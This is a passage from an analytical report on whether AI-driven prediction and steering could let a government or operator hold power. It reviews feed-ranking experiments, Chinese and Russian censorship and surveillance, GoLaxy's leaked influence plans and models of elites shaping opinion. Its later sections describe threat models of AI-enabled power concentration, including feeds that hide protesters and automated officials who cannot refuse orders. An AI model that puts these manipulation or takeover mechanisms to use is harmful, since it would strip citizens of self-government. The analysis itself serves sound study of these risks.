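| Account switched off | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks (controls: 1 week) | Near zero on polarisation and trust in the election; possibly fewer votes for Trump |

On Facebook, the newest-first feed cut uncivil content by almost half and raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. But these changes had no detectable effect on how hostile people felt towards the other party or how extreme their views were.

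The advertising result is less reassuring than it looks because most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters. On Facebook, 46% of presidential advertisements asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. The trial shows that the advertisements campaigns bought barely affected users' politics, but it leaves open what an operator could do by aiming persuasive material at undecided voters.

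Meta paid for the research but could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous and transparent but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence.

### What happened on X

X (formerly Twitter) used to let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so academics could run a trial without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

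People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not change their views, which matches the Facebook result. But people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the political questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party stayed the same.

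The researchers collected the posts that some participants saw under each setting. The algorithm made posts from news organisations 58% less common, conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the trial, conservative accounts made up a 60% larger share of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. This suggests that turning the algorithm off had no effect because users still followed the accounts it had introduced them to, and so kept seeing their posts.

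The finding has weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who pick that setting may react differently from people who don't. Compliance was mostly self-reported. The trial also doesn't show that anyone at X meant to shift people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

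For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they read them. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The trial included 1,256 people and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with altered feeds for the last seven.

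Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Ratings rose by 2.1 degrees among those who saw far fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 among those who saw only about 11 extra a day. About three-quarters of all participants noticed no change in their experience of X, and their use of the platform did not measurably change, so an operator could have made either adjustment without losing users.

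*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of this kind, tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the algorithms promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, the algorithms reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties fell by about 1.5 degrees. The algorithms had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

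### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about which results are labelled significant. Leaving Facebook reduced hostility towards the other party by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. The larger estimate counts as "no significant effect" because the researchers tested many outcomes and corrected for the likelihood that some would look significant by chance, while the smaller one passed its own study's test. Both are compatible with a small real effect but not a large one.

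The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, opinions about the news changed but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper identities may need much longer than a few weeks to shift. An operator might not mind, since a ruler who wants a war or a prosecution to be popular doesn't need people to change parties.

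The interventions also differed in precision. Switching to a chronological feed changes thousands of posts at once, and some of those changes work against each other, such as less incivility but more untrustworthy news. Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of post, chosen because earlier research linked it to hostility, and measured an effect within a week.

Longer treatment, by contrast, did not clearly produce larger effects. The ten-day trial moved feelings by about 2 degrees and the six-month trial by about 1.5. But the trials used different algorithms, and the longer one altered feeds only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones had less exposure to the altered feeds.

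All these trials treated scattered individuals, whose friends, newspapers and favourite accounts carried on as before. Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed still saw posts that had reached their friends through the algorithm. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, people would also get the altered mix second-hand, and those who post would start writing whatever the new ranking rewarded. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. This is plausible but untested, and such a change could also provoke a reaction that works against it, because journalists and opponents are more likely to notice a change that affects everyone.

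### Small effects and close elections

People who worry about feeds often argue that even a tiny effect is dangerous when one company reaches nearly everyone. Allcott and colleagues provide the best figure for testing this. In their sample, leaving Facebook lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. The estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set in advance, but they consider it large enough to matter in a close election.

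Take a state where 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 12,000, roughly as in Georgia in 2020. Suppose that 40% of the voters, or 2 million people, use Facebook as much as the participants did and respond in the same way. Every vote that switches changes the margin by two, so the effect of Facebook on the margin is

2 × 0.0116 × 2,000,000 ≈ 46,000 votes

That is nearly four times the winner's lead, but the estimate is very uncertain. At the low end of its 95% confidence interval, the effect would be about 9,000 votes, too few to change the result. Allcott and colleagues also point out that leaving Facebook hardly changed how people felt about Trump, which suggests an effect about 30% as large, or 14,000 votes, barely more than the lead. They warn that the estimate applies to people who agreed to give up Facebook for money, and that extending it to other voters requires strong assumptions.

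So the argument from scale holds for very close elections, if the estimate is roughly right. But the trial doesn't show that Facebook could have chosen the winner, because it compared Facebook as it was with no Facebook at all. That difference included everything that campaigns, activists and relatives posted there, and an operator could control only part of this by changing the ranking. Deliberate changes to the ranking might have less effect than the whole platform does. They might also have more, since the trial gives no evidence that anyone at Facebook was using the feed to help Trump.

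An operator would also have to act before it knew which elections would be close. Shifting the margin by one point could rescue a candidate who is half a point behind, but not a government that is ten points behind after a banking crisis. The operator could hold power this way only if its side was already popular enough to stay nearly level, or if the first narrow win let it change the rules. If another platform of similar reach favoured the other side, the two effects would largely cancel out.

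Universal reach also helps the operator by making its influence harder for outsiders to prove. Small shifts already take very large trials to detect, and if the operator has changed everyone's feed, there is no untreated group for comparison unless the operator keeps one for itself.

### Years of exposure

No experiment has compared people who spent ten years with an algorithmic feed with similar people who never had one. Most participants in the Facebook trials had used the platform for years before their feeds were changed. If the feed had already shaped their habits, friendships and choice of sources, a few weeks away would not undo that, and the trials would find little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found this happening within seven weeks.

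How much a small effect grows depends on how fast it fades. If a feed adds the same amount to a person's opinion every month and a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades every month, then

long-run effect = amount added per month / share that fades per month

If 0.03 standard deviations are added each month, the total levels off at 0.06 if half of it fades each month, but at 0.6 if only 5% does. A total of 0.06 would be hard to detect, while 0.6 would transform a country's politics. A researcher could not tell the two cases apart after a single month.

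The six-month trial offers some evidence against steady growth in the effect. Stray and colleagues think the effect had levelled off by the time they measured it, because users usually finish adapting to a change in a platform within about three months. This evidence applies to their algorithms and to hostility between parties, so we can infer little from it about teenagers who form their first political views in a feed, or about newspapers that slowly change what they cover to suit the ranking.

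The platforms are in the best position to find out how much power lies in choosing what people see. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users and usually disclose neither the methods nor the results. It proposes trials on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run their own feeds without the company's permission. Such trials could last for years, but only with people who choose to use those networks. An operator that already reaches a whole country does not have that limit.

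## How do governments use prediction and steering to keep control today?

People in the trials of feeds and chatbots could ignore them without fear of arrest. A government can combine the same methods with police and courts, which makes it harder to tell how much of its control comes from steering.

### Rulers who want to look competent

Stalin and Mao ruled by openly frightening people. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many later dictators survive by deceiving citizens into thinking the government is competent. Suppose a president has mismanaged the economy. Journalists and economists can see this, but most people only notice that they are poorer, which might be bad luck. The president bribes or censors the informed minority, blames foreigners for the downturn and holds elections. Open violence would damage the government's image of competence, so the president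 avoids or hides it.

In Guriev and Treisman's model, silencing people uses up money that could have raised living standards, so the method suits countries at a middling level of development. Plain repression is often cheaper where few people are educated, and a highly educated country has too many people to silence. In Peru in the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes for favourable coverage. When an aide suggested sending death threats to one hostile station owner, Montesinos instead stripped the man of his citizenship, and he lost his station under the rules on foreign ownership of the media.

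Guriev and Treisman tested whether dictators have become less violent, using records on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for those who started in the 1970s to 16% for those who started in the 2000s. Human rights groups watched the later rulers more closely, so the real decline may be larger.

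The end of the Cold War and pressure from abroad could also explain the decline, so it doesn't prove that manipulation replaced violence. Polls offer a more direct test. If rulers fool most of the public but not the well informed, graduates should be more critical than other people. In Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017, graduates approved of their leaders less than other people did in authoritarian states, but more in established democracies. Graduates were also less likely to believe their country's media were free, by up to 8 percentage points where censorship was heavy. That gap is modest for a theory in which public ignorance keeps the ruler in office, and some of the less educated may have been more afraid to answer honestly.

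These rulers relied on television, lawsuits and bribes, and did not need to predict what any individual would do. They also kept force in reserve. Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people after the attempted coup of 2016. Russia, one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples, made it a crime in 2022 to spread "false information" about its army. The official purpose of Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial recognition system, is to let passengers pay with their faces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Police also arrested some former protesters shortly before public holidays, before any protest had begun.

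### Censorship and distraction in China

China is the best-documented case, although it has an official ideology and is openly a one-party state. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, summarise their earlier finding that censors allow much criticism of the government but stop discussion that could bring crowds together. Censors may leave up an angry post about a corrupt mayor, which may even help the central government monitor the mayor, but they are much more likely to remove a post that could start a demonstration outside the mayor's office.

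Internet companies delete most of the censored posts in China. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how China has built for-profit firms into its censorship, surveillance and propaganda. The government coerces the companies, which delete posts because it could punish them for refusing, and steers readers, who face no threat but never see the posts.

Censors can also leave information online but make it harder to find. Guriev and Treisman cite research by Margaret Roberts showing that blocking information outright prompts some Chinese users to look for a way around the block, while making it harder to find does not.

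King and colleagues also studied posts that officials write while pretending to be ordinary citizens. In 2014 an anonymous blogger leaked the emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China, and the researchers extracted 43,757 such posts from them. Nearly all came from more than 200 government offices, although the writers were rumoured to be freelancers paid 50 cents a post. The researchers found no sign of payment by the post or of bots.

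About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary heroes. Almost none argued with anyone, though most observers had assumed that the writers argued with the government's critics. The posts came in bursts. Soon after deadly riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about the violence at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to change the subject, because arguing about the riots would have kept people talking about them.

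They estimate that officials across China wrote about 448 million of these posts a year, extrapolating from one district's leaked emails from 2013 and 2014. The archive shows what the writers did, but not whether the posts distracted readers. Language models could now write such posts with far less labour, but they wouldn't solve the problem of getting people to read them.

Chatbots are a newer target for censorship. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard explains how developers should test for compliance. They must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those used in the test. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more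 than 5% of those. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model avoid all political questions. How much these rules affect opinion depends partly on how often people ask chatbots about politics, which they seldom did in the American data.

Network equipment can censor each person differently. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose main product sits in the path of internet traffic and can handle a whole country's traffic. The product's operators can set separate rules for each user and read unencrypted web pages and passwords. The leak includes work logs and source code, which are better evidence than a sales brochure. But this capability does not show that any government routinely sets rules for individual users.

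### GoLaxy's plans and its known accounts

The system closest to the loop of observing, predicting and adjusting comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be its internal documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson concluded the company was building AI personas, fake people who could hold conversations and adapt to each target.

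The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a later analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. According to the analysis, GoLaxy's system first follows political news and public mood, then picks out people worth targeting, writes material in several styles and posts it through a network of fake accounts. In one project on Hong Kong, GoLaxy said it had narrowed 180,000 Twitter users to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders.

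| Task | What the documents describe | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Files on 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household records | The documents include profiles of named politicians |
| Monitoring | Daily tracking of political news and opinion | A report covering 634,448 items from one week before Taiwan's 2024 election |
| Creating personas | A plan for at least 100 virtual people who converse in three languages | No confirmed example |
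| Posting | Hundreds of automated accounts run from one dashboard | Four accounts that Doublethink Lab confidently attributes to GoLaxy |
| Changing opinion | Messages meant to divide Taiwanese society | No measurement |

The gap between the last two columns may partly reflect how well GoLaxy hides its accounts. But the company wrote some of this material to impress senior officials at the Academy, and it admits in the documents that building convincing accounts without getting caught remains a bottleneck. News reports also disagree on basic facts. The Record reports that GoLaxy had files on at least 117 Republican members of Congress, while The Online Citizen reports that it had data on every member of the 117th Congress. One of the two may have misread the number.

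GoLaxy denied the account when *The New York Times* asked about it, and sections of its website disappeared at about the same time. The documents list China's internet regulator and a military unit for psychological operations against Taiwan as GoLaxy clients, but Defense One (2025) notes that no one has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls the company. The Vanderbilt researchers, whom Schneier quotes in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, think the company has so far run active operations only in Asia and the Pacific.

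### When a prediction sends the police

At home, the Chinese government can act on a prediction without persuading anyone. Its Golden Shield Project, which began in 1998, links population databases to identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés. Some people, known as petitioners, travel to a higher authority to complain about a lower one. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey, according to a local official cited in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020).

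In Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Sania and colleagues report that it collects biometric, medical, location and communications data and electricity records, along with officials' notes on religious acts such as donating to a mosque. Cameras use advanced image recognition, including software meant to identify Uyghurs by their faces. But the step that determines who is detained appears to use simple rules rather than machine learning. The platform has no published record of predicting crime, though it is often called predictive policing. Some of its signs of danger are arbitrary, such as a change in facial expression.

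The platform's flags can lead to detention whether or not they are accurate. According to a police bulletin in the leaked "China Cables", which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. A loose rule for flagging people and a large database allowed the police to detain more people than they could have investigated individually.

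China's social credit system involves less prediction and steering than its reputation suggests. Most of it consists of records and blacklists, much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations, and there is no national score for every citizen. The best-known blacklist names people who have not complied with a court judgment, often over a debt, and bars them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some towns have given residents points, and the company behind the payment app Alipay ran a commercial rating called Sesame Credit, which many foreign reports confused with the government's system. A court blacklist needs no AI, and a travel ban is a punishment rather than a form of steering, though Sania and colleagues list social credit as an AI surveillance system that scores behaviour.

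### Does facial recognition prevent protest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues ran the best test of whether AI helps an authoritarian government keep order. They matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from facial recognition companies. They then compared prefectures (usually a city and the counties around it) from one quarter to the next.

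When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police and other security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. A check on whether unrest caused the purchases used unrest linked to local weather, which officials cannot control, and found a somewhat larger effect.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases work. Troubled places buy more of the technology, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protest. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather. Some conditions make unrest more likely, particularly when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. If the technology works, those conditions should lead to less unrest in places that have already bought a lot of it. With everything measured in standard deviations, they estimated

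unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI already bought) + other factors

In prefectures with average facial recognition, a one-unit increase in weather that favours unrest raised unrest by 0.92. In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where the prefecture had also bought cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result just reflects richer or better-run local governments.

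The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise and, in the simplest version of the analysis, barely statistically significant. The data also cover news reports of unrest, and only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott, though the pattern was similar for all three.

The study does not show how the technology reduced unrest. Police may have identified and arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home because a camera could recognise them. Both depend on the threat of punishment. Beraja and colleagues place their work in a literature on states that predict and shape behaviour with individually targeted rewards and penalties, but they measured the effects of facial recognition.

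The study also found that a firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Government spending on repression can therefore help fund better AI, which the government can then buy.

### Surveillance and the number of prisoners

Xu argues that better surveillance gives governments less reason to placate the public. Suppose 1,000 residents of a county are angry about a land sale, and ten of them are ready to organise a protest. If officials do not know who the ten are, they may build a clinic to placate most of the other 990. If surveillance identifies the ten, officials can arrest them and skip the clinic. Without this effect, better surveillance might be expected to reduce repression, since a government that knows its opponents has no need to punish people at random.

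Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that got new surveillance systems early with those that did not. After the first phase of the Golden Shield Project, security spending in the early counties rose by an extra 4% to 12%, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. These places recorded 0.1 more political prisoners a year than others. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly where there was more surveillance.

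In these counties, surveillance therefore made repression more targeted and more common, and partly replaced public spending. The number of extra prisoners was small, however, since 0.1 more a year in each of 660 places is 66 people a year, in a country of 1.4 billion. Arresting a few organisers may prevent protests that thousands would have joined, which would fit the findings on facial recognition. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

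Better information does not always lead governments to use force against fewer people. In Xinjiang, the police treated ordinary religious and private behaviour as grounds for suspicion, and the kind of data used elsewhere to find a few activists helped them fill camps. The number of people a government punishes depends on what it counts as a threat as well as on what it knows.

Most people under surveillance never meet the police, but being watched may still change what they do. Xu (2022) found that in China, digital surveillance and surveillance by human agents both deter political participation. Because digital surveillance is less intrusive, Xu expects that governments can expand it without much resistance. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* finds that it also makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and each other. The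 effect fades as people get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of breaking a rule. This suggests that they were responding to the chance of punishment, and that cameras affect behavior less when punishment does not follow.

### What democracies do

Democratic governments use many of the same tools, although courts, journalists and rival parties can expose or stop them. These governments can buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. In letters released in January 2024, the US National Security Agency confirmed that it had bought records of Americans' internet use from commercial data brokers. Sania and colleagues describe how governments also get data through Flock Safety, a private company whose cameras read licence plates in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses and neighbourhood associations own the data their cameras collect, and informal sharing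 lets federal agencies get round state laws. Officers must record why they search the database, but many give reasons too vague to audit.

These systems find people rather than steer them, and democracies sometimes shut them down. Amsterdam built software to detect welfare fraud, found in tests that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and abandoned it. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared in the US, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, it was the only one officials had formally dismantled after audits. They looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices to later work, so their comparison cannot show how well democratic safeguards work overall.

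Many democracies steer people's behaviour through behavioural-insight units, often called nudge units, which redesign letters, forms and reminders to encourage people to pay taxes on time, for example, or get vaccinated. Britain set up the first well-known one in 2010. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos reviewed 126 trials by two such units in the United States, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. A gain of 1.4 points is worthwhile when it takes only a better letter. But most of these nudges asked for something small that people had little reason to resist, so similar letters are unlikely to make citizens accept a government they want to remove.

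Democracies also run covert propaganda abroad. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine, when few other vaccines were available there. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a network of fake accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East. Most of its posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the accounts had over 1,000 followers.

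### Steering the many by coercing the few

No study has separated the effects of steering from those of force, but governments sometimes try to steer people they cannot arrest. The American accounts got little attention. China's government had profiles of Taiwan's politicians and wanted the ruling party out, yet that party's candidate, William Lai, won the presidency in January 2024. Nobody knows how large GoLaxy's campaign was or what would have happened without it, so we can't conclude from one election that it failed. These cases suggest that profiles and fake accounts are far less powerful when the audience has other sources of news and no reason to fear the sender.

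The comparison is not entirely fair to steering, because a government also controls more of the media at home. The best evidence that steering works is that some of the rulers Guriev and Treisman studied were popular. Most experts believe that Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Hugo Chávez each had real public support for long periods, which fear alone would not produce. But these rulers had to bribe, sue or jail editors, station owners and rival candidates before the public heard mostly one side. In China, a reader who never sees a call to protest has also been steered, but only because a company fears the regulator and the call's writer may fear the police.

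Governments therefore seem to use force mainly on the small number of people who could inform or organise the rest, and steering on everyone else. If a government stopped coercing those few, its feeds and cheerleading posts would have to compete with critics, and researchers have found only small effects wherever they have measured steering under competition. Prediction has so far mainly helped governments choose whom to coerce, and Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China yet owes its political stability mainly to AI.

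## Could control by steering last without force?

Governments that steer their citizens today also jail or threaten the few who could organise the rest. The argument that AI could make this unnecessary is that its operator could use prediction to find discontent early, keep opponents from learning how many people agree with them, lead people to want what the operator wants, and use machines to replace the workers and officials who might refuse to cooperate.

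### Finding discontent early

Rulers have always had trouble learning what people think of them, because people praise rulers they fear. A ruler who discovers anger only when a crowd forms can do little except give in or send troops. But if software detects a rise in angry messages about bread prices in one province, the government can subsidise bread there, sack the governor or fill people's feeds with other subjects before anyone plans a march.

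The same early warning also helps the police. Sania and colleagues point out that AI greatly reduces the labour needed to watch a population, and that the results feed predictive policing and "anticipatory repression", in which a government acts against opponents before they do anything. Early detection therefore reduces the need for force only if the ruler prefers to respond with material concessions.

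### Why people who agree may stay silent

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people hide their real opinions in public because of what others seem to think or may do. When many people do this, each underestimates how many others privately agree. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone.

Suppose all 100 residents of a town want the mayor to resign, but most will say so only after enough others have. They learn from a local news feed who has spoken out.

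| Number of residents | Will protest once they see at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody else |
| 10 | 3 protesters |
| 25 | 12 protesters |
| 60 | 30 protesters |

The first five speak out, which is enough for the next ten to join. The next 25 join when they see 15 protesters, and the last 60 join when they see 40, so the whole town protests.

Now suppose the feed's operator hides three of the first five protesters. The other residents see only two, so nobody joins and the protest stops at five people, even though all 100 residents still want the mayor gone. But if the operator hides only two, the ten people in the second group see three protesters and join, and the whole town follows. A ruler can therefore look secure until just before a revolt, and a small mistake by the operator can start one.

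Hiding voices works best when few people dare to speak first. If 20 residents were willing to protest alone, the operator would have to hide 18 of them. People may keep quiet because they fear losing friends or a job, but they may also fear the police, so this mechanism often depends on force. Sometimes the belief that someone is watching is enough to keep people quiet. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could be watching any inmate at any time. People who think an algorithm sees everything censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor.

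### Wanting what the operator wants

An operator that could prevent grievances would not need to hide opposition. Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote the power concentration profile discussed earlier, describes such a society in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, but small groups in the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and they go along happily because they are getting richer. A handful of people decide on investment and foreign policy and shape what everyone else believes.

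This scenario relies heavily on money. The evidence that AI can create lasting new preferences is weak. The persuasion trials changed opinions on single issues, and where they followed up, most of the change faded within months. Schools and churches do form lifelong loyalties, so it is possible to shape people deeply, but nobody has tested whether an AI assistant used from childhood could do the same on purpose. Linch worries that AI persuasion could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through a better process of reflection.

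### Officials who cannot refuse

Even an unpopular ruler needs people to collect taxes, run power stations and guard the palace, and any of them might refuse. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* calls replacing these people with AI "coalition substitution". An automated official does not resign in protest or leak documents unless someone designed it to. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that heads of state have had to keep the loyalty of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could otherwise remove them. Loyal AI systems would weaken that check too.

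Ordinary people would lose influence for a similar reason. Hadshar argues that a government that cancels an election today risks strikes and an uprising that would damage the economy. If machines did all the work, a strike would not harm the government, and an automated army could defeat any uprising. This loss of influence might take a long time. Hadshar accepts that AI may automate office work first, so manual workers could become more valuable before becoming less so, and could use those years to strengthen institutions.

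This mechanism would probably do the most to make control last, but it relies on force rather than steering. A ruler with an automated army has more force than any earlier ruler, even if the army is never used. 80,000 Hours suggests that rulers who were certain of staying in power would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, though some might do so out of spite or fanaticism. Such a country could look free of coercion because everyone knew that resistance was hopeless.

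### A model of rulers who choose public opinion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to study what rulers would do with public opinion if AI made it cheap to change. The model has one ruling group, or elite, and makes these assumptions:

- In each period there are two possible policies. Circumstances determine which one the elite wants, and it does not know which it will want next time.
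- The elite can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it.
- The elite can shift public support, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving 20% of people costs more than twice as much as moving 10%.
- Opinion stays where the elite leaves it.

The elite may be selfish or may want what is best for everyone.

Suppose that getting its way is worth 100 to the elite each year, and that moving support by x percentage points costs x²/10. This year the elite wants to build a dam, which 80% of people support. There is a 50% chance that next year it will want to scrap the dam. If it does nothing now, it may then have to move opinion by 30 points, which would cost 90, so its expected cost is 45. But it can also spend 10 now to reduce support to 70%. The dam still goes ahead, and a reversal next year would cost only 40. The expected cost over both years is

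10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30

The elite therefore gains by campaigning against its own popular policy. Kunievsky proves that an elite without rivals never moves opinion away from an even split and, once opinion is evenly split, keeps it there. A divided public is useful to the elite because it can shift the majority either way with very little effort.

The elite intervenes in more cases when persuasion costs less. If 90% of people support the dam, a reversal next year would cost 160, which is more than it is worth. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 50, from the half chance of not getting its way, while the best two-step plan for moving opinion costs about 53, so the elite leaves opinion alone. If AI halves the cost of persuasion, the two-step plan costs about 27. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 40, from the half chance of needing a reversal that now costs 80, so the elite starts dividing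 the public.

Better forecasts of what the elite will want can either increase or reduce its reason to divide the public now. If the elite is fairly sure it will keep wanting the dam, it has less reason to prepare for a reversal. But if it wants the dam only because of unusual circumstances that will probably pass, it has more reason to divide the public now.

"Polarization" here means an even split over a policy, such as whether to build a dam, and doesn't imply that the two sides hate each other.

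### When rival elites take turns

Kunievsky then adds a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy and holds power in every other period. This makes an even split risky, because the rival can tip it just as cheaply. The rival would spend up to 100 to get its way, which at the costs above is enough to shift support by about 32 points. So if the first elite leaves support for the dam at 82% or more, the rival will not overturn it. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions, and an elite that aims for one makes the public more united.

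The protection weakens as persuasion gets cheaper. At half the cost, the first elite would have to raise support to about 95% to deter its rival. Below 40% of the original cost, the rival could profitably overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations of long contests, high costs can keep opinion near consensus, while very low costs bring it back to an even split. These are numerical examples, so they don't prove that competition generally unites or divides a society.

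When the two elites alternate, each gets its way only part of the time, so neither has lasting control. An elite without rivals always gets its way once opinion is evenly split, but only because nobody else in the model can move opinion. In reality, a new party or a foreign government could tip the same public just as easily.

Two other assumptions make control look easier than it would be. The first is that opinion never drifts back, whereas most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappeared within a year. If the effects of the elite's campaigns faded in the same way, the elite would have to keep paying for them. The second is that the public never notices or resents what the elite is doing. On the other hand, the model's elite gives way when it lacks a majority, which a ruler with an automated army would not have to do.

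### What could break the operator's hold

Other governments ended some of the worst dictatorships. Hadshar notes that foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a long and visible competition with countries that ran things differently. Rivals could also use AI to steer people in the opposite direction, but they may be much weaker. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access to the most capable AI among the factors that would make a seizure of power more likely. According to Forethought's summary of that work, *AI-enabled coups*, company executives or officials could demand such access, citing security or productivity. Rivals could also agree to share power. Hadshar thinks a group of executives from evenly matched companies could hold a dangerous amount of it, so even if competition prevents rule by one person, it may not prevent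 rule by a few.

Errors in prediction could provoke the anger that the operator wants to prevent. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats to the government. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The police make thousands of enemies if they visit everyone on the list, but the government misses real opponents if it raises the threshold for a flag. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can remove this tradeoff.

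That claim is too strong, because a system that was 99.99% accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people. But nobody has shown that AI can identify future rebels nearly that accurately, and many people who join a revolt may not have intended to a week earlier.

The argument also applies much more to force than to steering. If the operator responds to a flag by showing someone more football and fewer articles about corruption, the 10,000 innocent people have little to complain about and probably won't notice, so the operator can be wrong about most of the people it targets and still keep steering.

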